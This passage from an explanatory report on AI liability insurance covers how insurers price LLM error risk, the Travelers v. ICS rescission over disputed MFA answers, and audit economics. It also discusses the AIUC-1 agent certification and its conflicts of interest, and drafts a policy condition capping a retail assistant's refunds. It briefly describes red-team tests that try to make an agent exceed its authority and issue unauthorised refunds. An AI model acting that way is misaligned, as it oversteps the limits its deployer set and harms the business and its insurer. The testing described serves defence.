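Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidental failures could be easier to model, but they expect AI to change too fast for this to help much. They make an exception for narrow uses where AI has been running for some time, and note that a few insurers have sold performance guarantees for years. The retailer's assistant has a fairly narrow job, so it may fit the exception until the retailer changes the model or adds a tool. An error rate the insurer measured before the change could then be badly wrong.

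The insurer also needs claims data to turn an error rate into an expected loss. Suppose 150 customers a day get a false answer. Most will never notice, some will complain, and perhaps one in 100,000 will be hurt and sue, which would mean about one lawsuit every two years. If one in 10,000 sued instead, there would be about five a year. Testing the assistant can't show which rate is right.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that without independent evaluation of models, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. Evaluation would help insurers estimate how often models make errors, but they would remain uncertain about how much those errors cost until they had seen more claims.

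Claims are also too rare to show quickly whether a required safeguard works. Suppose 2 percent of retailers make an AI claim each year, and a safeguard would cut this to 1 percent. An insurer would need to follow about 2,300 retailers with the safeguard and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few insurers are likely to have that many AI policies soon.

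Errors are much more common than claims, so an insurer can detect a change in them sooner. If a safeguard cuts the share of unsupported answers from 6 percent to 3 percent, checking about 750 answers with it and 750 without it gives the same chance of detecting the difference. This takes 250 hours of work if two people each spend five minutes on every answer. An insurer could therefore learn within weeks whether a safeguard reduces errors, then use several years of claims to check whether fewer errors lead to smaller losses.

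Proper adoption of required safeguards is the weakest part of the cyber record, and it may be even weaker for LLMs. MFA has a standard meaning, and a firm can list the accounts that use it, but "output filter" could mean a list of forbidden words or a carefully tested classifier. A retailer could therefore satisfy a requirement to have one with almost any software. If insurers choose whom to cover by self-reported answers, as they did in Ning's data, deployers will have a reason to install the cheapest filter that lets them answer yes.

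Cyber insurers often couldn't compare safeguards because they couldn't learn which controls were active when an attack happened. With an LLM deployment, the retailer can log which filter checked each answer and the result. An insurer that gets these records with every claim could compare the safeguards. The retailer's lawyers might object because a plaintiff could use the same records, so the insurer would need to agree on access before the first claim.

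Insurers would also have to pool their data to cover thousands of retailers, so they would need to describe safeguards and incidents in the same way. Woods and Moore found that cyber insurers recorded claims in inconsistent formats, which made the claims hard to combine. Trout wants AI insurers to standardise and share incident data, while Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report incidents. Either approach would make it easier to resolve their disagreement about insurance.

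## Turning a verified safeguard into a policy condition

An underwriter who decides that the retailer's $200 refund limit matters still has to write it into the insurance contract. The wording determines who checks the limit, when they check it, and what the retailer loses if the limit doesn't work.

### Questions, warranties and conditions

Most insurers start by asking about the safeguard on the application form. If an important answer is false, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. The policyholder then has no cover for any claim, even one unrelated to the false answer.

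A warranty is a promise in the policy, for example that the refund limit works now and will keep working. Traditionally, a policyholder that broke a warranty could lose its cover even if the breach had nothing to do with the loss, though many places have softened that rule. A condition of cover is often narrower, setting out something the retailer must do before the insurer will pay a certain kind of claim. The legal effect of both depends on local law and the policy's wording, so the policy should state what happens after a breach.

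An insurer can also offer a discount for a safeguard, monitor it throughout the policy, or audit it after a claim.

| Instrument | Who checks | When | If the answer was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application question | Often nobody, until there is a claim | Before the sale or after a loss | The insurer may rescind the whole policy |
| Warranty | The insurer's investigators | Usually after a loss | The retailer may lose all cover, or lose it until it repairs the breach |
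| Condition of cover | An auditor or the insurer's investigators | On dates set in the policy, or after a loss | The insurer can refuse the claims the condition applies to |
| Discount | The underwriter, usually from the form | Before the sale | The retailer may have to repay the discount or may lose a claim |
| Continuous monitoring | The insurer's software | Throughout the policy | The insurer can warn the retailer, and the policy may let it raise the price or suspend cover |
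| Audit after a claim | An investigator the insurer pays | After a loss | The insurer can refuse the claim or try to rescind the policy |

Cyber insurers have relied mostly on what applicants tell them. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with nine British underwriters. Eight used application forms and seven telephoned applicants, but only three used external audits and one used on-site audits.

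Policy terms have often been vague as well. Panda and colleagues cite an early study of policies that excluded losses from a "failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security". A retailer can't tell in advance whether a weekly check of its refund limit would count as reasonable. A 2017 study found that most policies excluded dishonest acts, but few prescribed particular security procedures.

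### Travelers v. International Control Services

A 2022 lawsuit shows what can happen when an insurer checks an applicant's answer only after a loss. In December 2020, attackers used an administrator's username and password to break into the systems of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS disclosed the break-in when it applied to Travelers for cyber insurance, and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

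*Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an article by the law firm Taft, quotes the two answers in dispute. On the application form, ICS answered yes when asked whether it required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". On a separate MFA form, it answered yes for "All internal & remote admin access to organization's endpoints/servers". ICS's president signed both documents.

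The policy began on April 4, 2022, and provided up to $1 million of cover. In May, ransomware attackers got into a server. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not on the server, according to a summary of the complaint by another law firm, Reed Smith (2022). Travelers sued on July 6, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known this.

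The two companies settled within two months. On August 26 they jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", and agreed that ICS would have no cover for any past, present or future claim. Insurance Journal reports that each side paid its own legal costs. The court entered the order on August 30.

No judge or jury decided whether the answers were false. Bortnick and Meer note in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers* that the parties agreed only that Travelers *asserted* it had relied on incorrect statements. The case is therefore weak authority on what counts as a false answer, but it shows that a firm can lose its whole policy over a disputed one.

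Taft, writing before the settlement, thought ICS had reasonable defences. The question on the application form did not mention servers. The MFA form did, but an employee who needed a security badge to enter the server room and a password to log in was arguably using two factors. If staff had to pass MFA to enter the network remotely, a jury might also have accepted that remote access to the servers required MFA.

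The signature block gave ICS another defence. Under Illinois law, an insurer can void a policy over a false answer if the applicant meant to deceive, or if the answer materially affected the insurer's decision or the risk. But ICS had certified its answers only to the best of its knowledge and belief, so Taft argues that Travelers would have had to prove ICS knew they were false.

Other kinds of insurance have the same problem with late checks. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a contractor, BRB, that was in its third policy period with Travelers when an employee was injured on an elevator project. Travelers learned what work BRB really did only when it investigated the claim, and then tried to rescind. New York law, too, requires a misstatement to be material for an insurer to rescind.

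In March 2022, Travelers could probably have found the gap at ICS by asking an administrator to log in to a server during a video call. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* concludes that failing to validate an applicant's answers is costly for both the insurer and the policyholder.

### When it is cheaper to check after a loss

Insurers still have a good financial reason to wait, which Panda and colleagues set out in a mathematical model. In the model, some firms have invested in a safeguard and others have not, and the insurer can't tell which. Any firm can claim a discount by saying it has the safeguard. The insurer can audit a firm only after a breach, and it refuses to pay if the audit shows that the firm lacked the safeguard.

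The figures came from insurers' price filings and other published data. A firm paid a premium of $3,630, with a discount of up to 25 percent. It had a 1.5 percent chance of a breach each year, and the median loss was $170,000. An audit cost between $5,000 and $100,000.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such firms. Auditing all of them before the sale would cost at least $5 million, which is more than the $3.63 million they pay in premiums. About 15 will have a breach during the year, and auditing only those would cost $75,000.

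Even after a breach, an audit isn't always worth its cost. Let *φ* be the share of firms that have the safeguard, *l* the loss and *a* the cost of an audit. If every firm claims the discount, an audit has a 1 − *φ* chance of saving the insurer the whole payment, so it is worthwhile when

(1 − *φ*) × *l* > *a*.

If an audit costs $5,000, the insurer should keep auditing unless more than 97 percent of firms have the safeguard. If it costs $100,000, the insurer should stop once the share passes 41 percent, and firms without the safeguard can then claim the discount without being caught.

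This rule probably makes audits look less useful than they are, because it ignores what an insurer can learn from the breach itself. Panda and colleagues assume that a firewall cuts the chance of a breach by 80 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 firms lack one, those 200 would have about three breaches a year in total and the other 800 would have two or three, so more than half of all claims would come from the fifth of firms without a firewall.

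The insurer also doesn't have to audit every claim to deter lying. A firm that lies keeps the discount *d* for certain, but loses *l* if it has a breach, with probability *β*, and the insurer then audits it, with probability *θ*. For a firm that cares only about its average costs, lying stops being profitable when

*θ* = *d* / (*β* × *l*).

To deter false answers about a safeguard, an insurer that offers a 5 percent discount, worth about $180, has to audit 7 percent of claims from firms that took it. For a 25 percent discount, worth about $910, it has to audit 36 percent. Firms that dislike risk need less deterrence. A generous discount for a safeguard that nobody checks is a poor idea because it increases the reward for a false answer.

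In 2019, Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a claim because a firm had not followed the security practices it reported. They inferred that most insurers never audited, although some refusals may have been private.

### The honest firm that misread the question

The model treats a careless firm the same as a fraudulent one. A firm that misunderstands the MFA question saves at most $910 and can lose $170,000. Meanwhile, it pays at least $2,720 a year for a policy that may be worthless.

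The threat of an audit can't make this firm more careful about its answer, because the firm believes the answer is true. Audits after a loss therefore deter fraud much better than they prevent mistakes. They also give the insurer little financial reason to correct mistakes earlier. In the example with 200 unprotected firms, refusing three claims would save the insurer $510,000, and it would already have collected premiums from those firms. An insurer that refuses claims may lose customers, but only if they hear about the refusals.

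A better question would prevent some of these mistakes. Bortnick and Meer point out that an average chief executive may not fully understand the technical questions on a cyber form, and they report a growing consensus that technology and security chiefs should answer them. At the retailer, the engineer who maintains the payment software should answer the question about refund limits.

Checking a safeguard before a loss makes sense when the check costs less than it saves on average. Suppose an hour's test of the refund limit costs $200, one retailer in 20 has a broken limit, and a broken limit costs $10,000 a year on average. The test then saves an average of $500, and repairing a broken limit may take an engineer only a few minutes. Judging the quality of every supervisor's decisions costs far more, so an insurer might reasonably leave that for larger policies or for an audit after a claim.

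### What AIUC-1 requires

Insurers can avoid designing their own checks by accepting a certificate. The best-developed example linked to insurance is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as reported by Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

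AIUC supplied the July 15, 2026 text of the standard with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The text separates what a company should do from what it may do.

| Safeguard | What the company should do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record inputs, processing steps, outputs and tool calls, and control access to the logs | Make logs tamper-evident and record human approvals |
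| Output filters | Block harmful and out-of-scope responses | Measure how well the filters for harmful responses perform |
| Retrieval grounding | Check facts and sources, for example by requiring citations | Show users how confident the system is |
| Human escalation | Define and detect high-risk outputs, if it selects this optional requirement | Have people review those outputs or approve sensitive actions |
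| Red-teaming | Run adversarial tests at least quarterly, and assign someone to fix each failure | Combine these tests with wider security testing |

Human escalation is the weakest of the five. The requirement to flag high-risk outputs is optional, and even a company that selects it may leave out the human review. A deployer could apparently earn the certificate without a person approving any refunds. The standard does call for transaction caps on an agent's tools, which may help the retailer more than review by an inattentive supervisor would.

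The requirements also set no minimum recall for a filter and no maximum rate of false answers. AIUC's testers must apply some standard to decide whether an agent passes, so an underwriter should ask for the test results and pass marks as well as the certificate.

Companies provide three types of evidence: adversarial tests, technical controls that an auditor can review in code, and written policies (Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*). Some of this evidence is weaker than the tests. In a copy of an earlier release, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* lists a screenshot of the code or settings as typical evidence of logging, with a check every 12 months. The screenshot shows that a log exists but doesn't establish that it is complete.

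AIUC's example of good evidence fits the retailer almost exactly. In the example, an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund. The company would show the settings that restrict its payment tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report would give the pass mark, any failures, the repairs and the retest. The example includes human approval only as a supplement.

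Outside testers must repeat the tests for harmful, out-of-scope and false answers and for unsafe tool calls at least every three months. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, a certified vendor, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if these tests continue. This is much better than an annual questionnaire, but a fault that starts the day after a test could still last three months. If the fault let fraudsters collect ten $190 refunds a day, the retailer would lose about $170,000 in that time.

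### What the certificate covers

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular system, not to all of a company's AI use. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn one. Its certificate covers only one platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data flows. Zeltser warns that a vague scope usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer uses.

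If the retailer buys its assistant from a certified supplier, the certificate, like a supplier's SOC 2 report, would not cover the retailer's own system prompt, documents or refund limit. AIUC likewise told the Financial Stability Board that certificates for a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. An insurer could accept the supplier's certificate as evidence about the product and then test only the parts that the retailer controls.

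In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's examination of a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The certification is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

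Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers general matters such as who can change a company's software, while AIUC-1 adds tests of how an agent behaves.

### Who pays the tester, and who bears the loss

AIUC writes the standard, conducts the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser relays Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated. The agencies' inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

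Schellman, the first outside auditor to be accredited, describes its role as collecting evidence and writing detailed reports, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. But AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside body accredits those who certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so the auditor faces the usual pressure to please a client.

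According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps a company fix gaps in its policies and technology before testing its agent. This help may well make the agent safer, but it means that AIUC partly judges its own advice, and a failed test would reflect badly on AIUC as well as the company.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money directly from losses on certified agents. This is a good argument in principle, and it sets AIUC apart from rating agencies, which did not have to pay when bonds they had rated highly failed. In practice, its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Zeno.FM's notes on an interview with AIUC and Schellman link the insurance to Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, so other companies may bear a large part.

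Suppose a certificate earns the certifier $30,000, and passing one weak agent adds $100,000 to expected claims. A certifier that bore all of those claims would lose $70,000 by passing the agent. If it bore a tenth of them, it would gain $20,000. If the vendor bought the certificate but no insurance, the certifier would bear none of the claims and gain the full $30,000. Damage to its reputation could still deter it from passing weak agents, though perhaps not until several certified agents had failed.

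An underwriter at another insurer should therefore ask AIUC what share of losses it bears, how many certified agents it insures and how many applicants have failed. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of claims from certified agents with claims from similar uncertified agents. That comparison could still mislead, because companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful, just as companies with the cyber controls that Marsh studied may have been.

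AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could give many institutions the same false confidence at once. An insurer can reduce that risk by planting some of its own tests at certified companies. If the results conflict with the certificate, the insurer has evidence about how reliable the tests and the certificate are.

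### Rewriting a question about human oversight

The question "Do you have human oversight?" has the same weakness as the first MFA question in the Travelers case, because it doesn't specify what the oversight applies to.

Suppose the retailer wants a policy for 2027 that covers losses from fraudulent refunds. The insurer could replace the question with this condition:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
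| System | The support assistant on the website and in the mobile app, in every language |
| Requirement | The payment software releases no refund or store credit above $200 until a supervisor approves it. Payments on one order within 30 days count together |
| Staffing | At least two supervisors are on duty each day, and requests wait when neither is available |
| Monthly evidence | The retailer sends the payment processor's list of refunds and its own list of store credits, with an approval matched to each case the limit covers |
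| Quarterly test | An auditor chosen by the insurer tries to get more than $200 by each route without approval, and plants 100 bad refund requests among the supervisors' cases |
| Pass mark | No money or credit moves without approval, and supervisors refuse at least 80 of the planted requests |
| Next test | By March 31, 2027, or within 14 days of a material change, whichever comes first |
| After a failure | The retailer tells the insurer within two days and stops the assistant from issuing refunds until it repairs the limit |

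The requirement also covers split refunds and store credit, which a simple limit would miss. The staffing figure is based on the retailer's large refund requests, which number about 50 a day. At eight minutes each, reviewing them takes nearly seven hours, slightly more than one supervisor can do in a shift.

To test the payment software, the auditor needs only one attempt by each route, including a split refund, and can use the monthly lists to look for exceptions. Judging the supervisors takes many more cases, but 100 planted requests spread over the quarter add only one or two a day. The auditor should mix in correct requests as controls.

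The pass mark of 80 also allows for luck. A team that catches 85 percent of bad requests in the long run would fail about one test in 15, while a team that catches only 70 percent would pass about one in 60. Because a good team will sometimes fail, a score below 80 should lead to a second test and a look at the supervisors' workload before the insurer refuses any claims.

The policy should also limit how much cover the retailer can lose. If the payment software releases large refunds without approval, the insurer could refuse claims for those refunds until the retailer repairs the software. The retailer would keep its cover for everything else, such as a lawsuit over bad advice about a heater. The insurer should rescind the whole policy only if the retailer knowingly lied, for example by inventing approvals.

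This condition covers only refund approvals. If the insurer also wants injured customers to reach a person, it needs a separate condition. For example, it could require a human reply within ten minutes, at any hour, to any message that mentions a burn.

The planted requests are the expensive part. Preparing 100 of them at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which costs roughly $3,300 at $200 an hour, or more than $13,000 a year if repeated every quarter. For a retailer that pays a $5,000 premium, the insurer should keep the software limit and the monthly lists, which a program can compare in seconds, and plant requests only if the lists show something odd.
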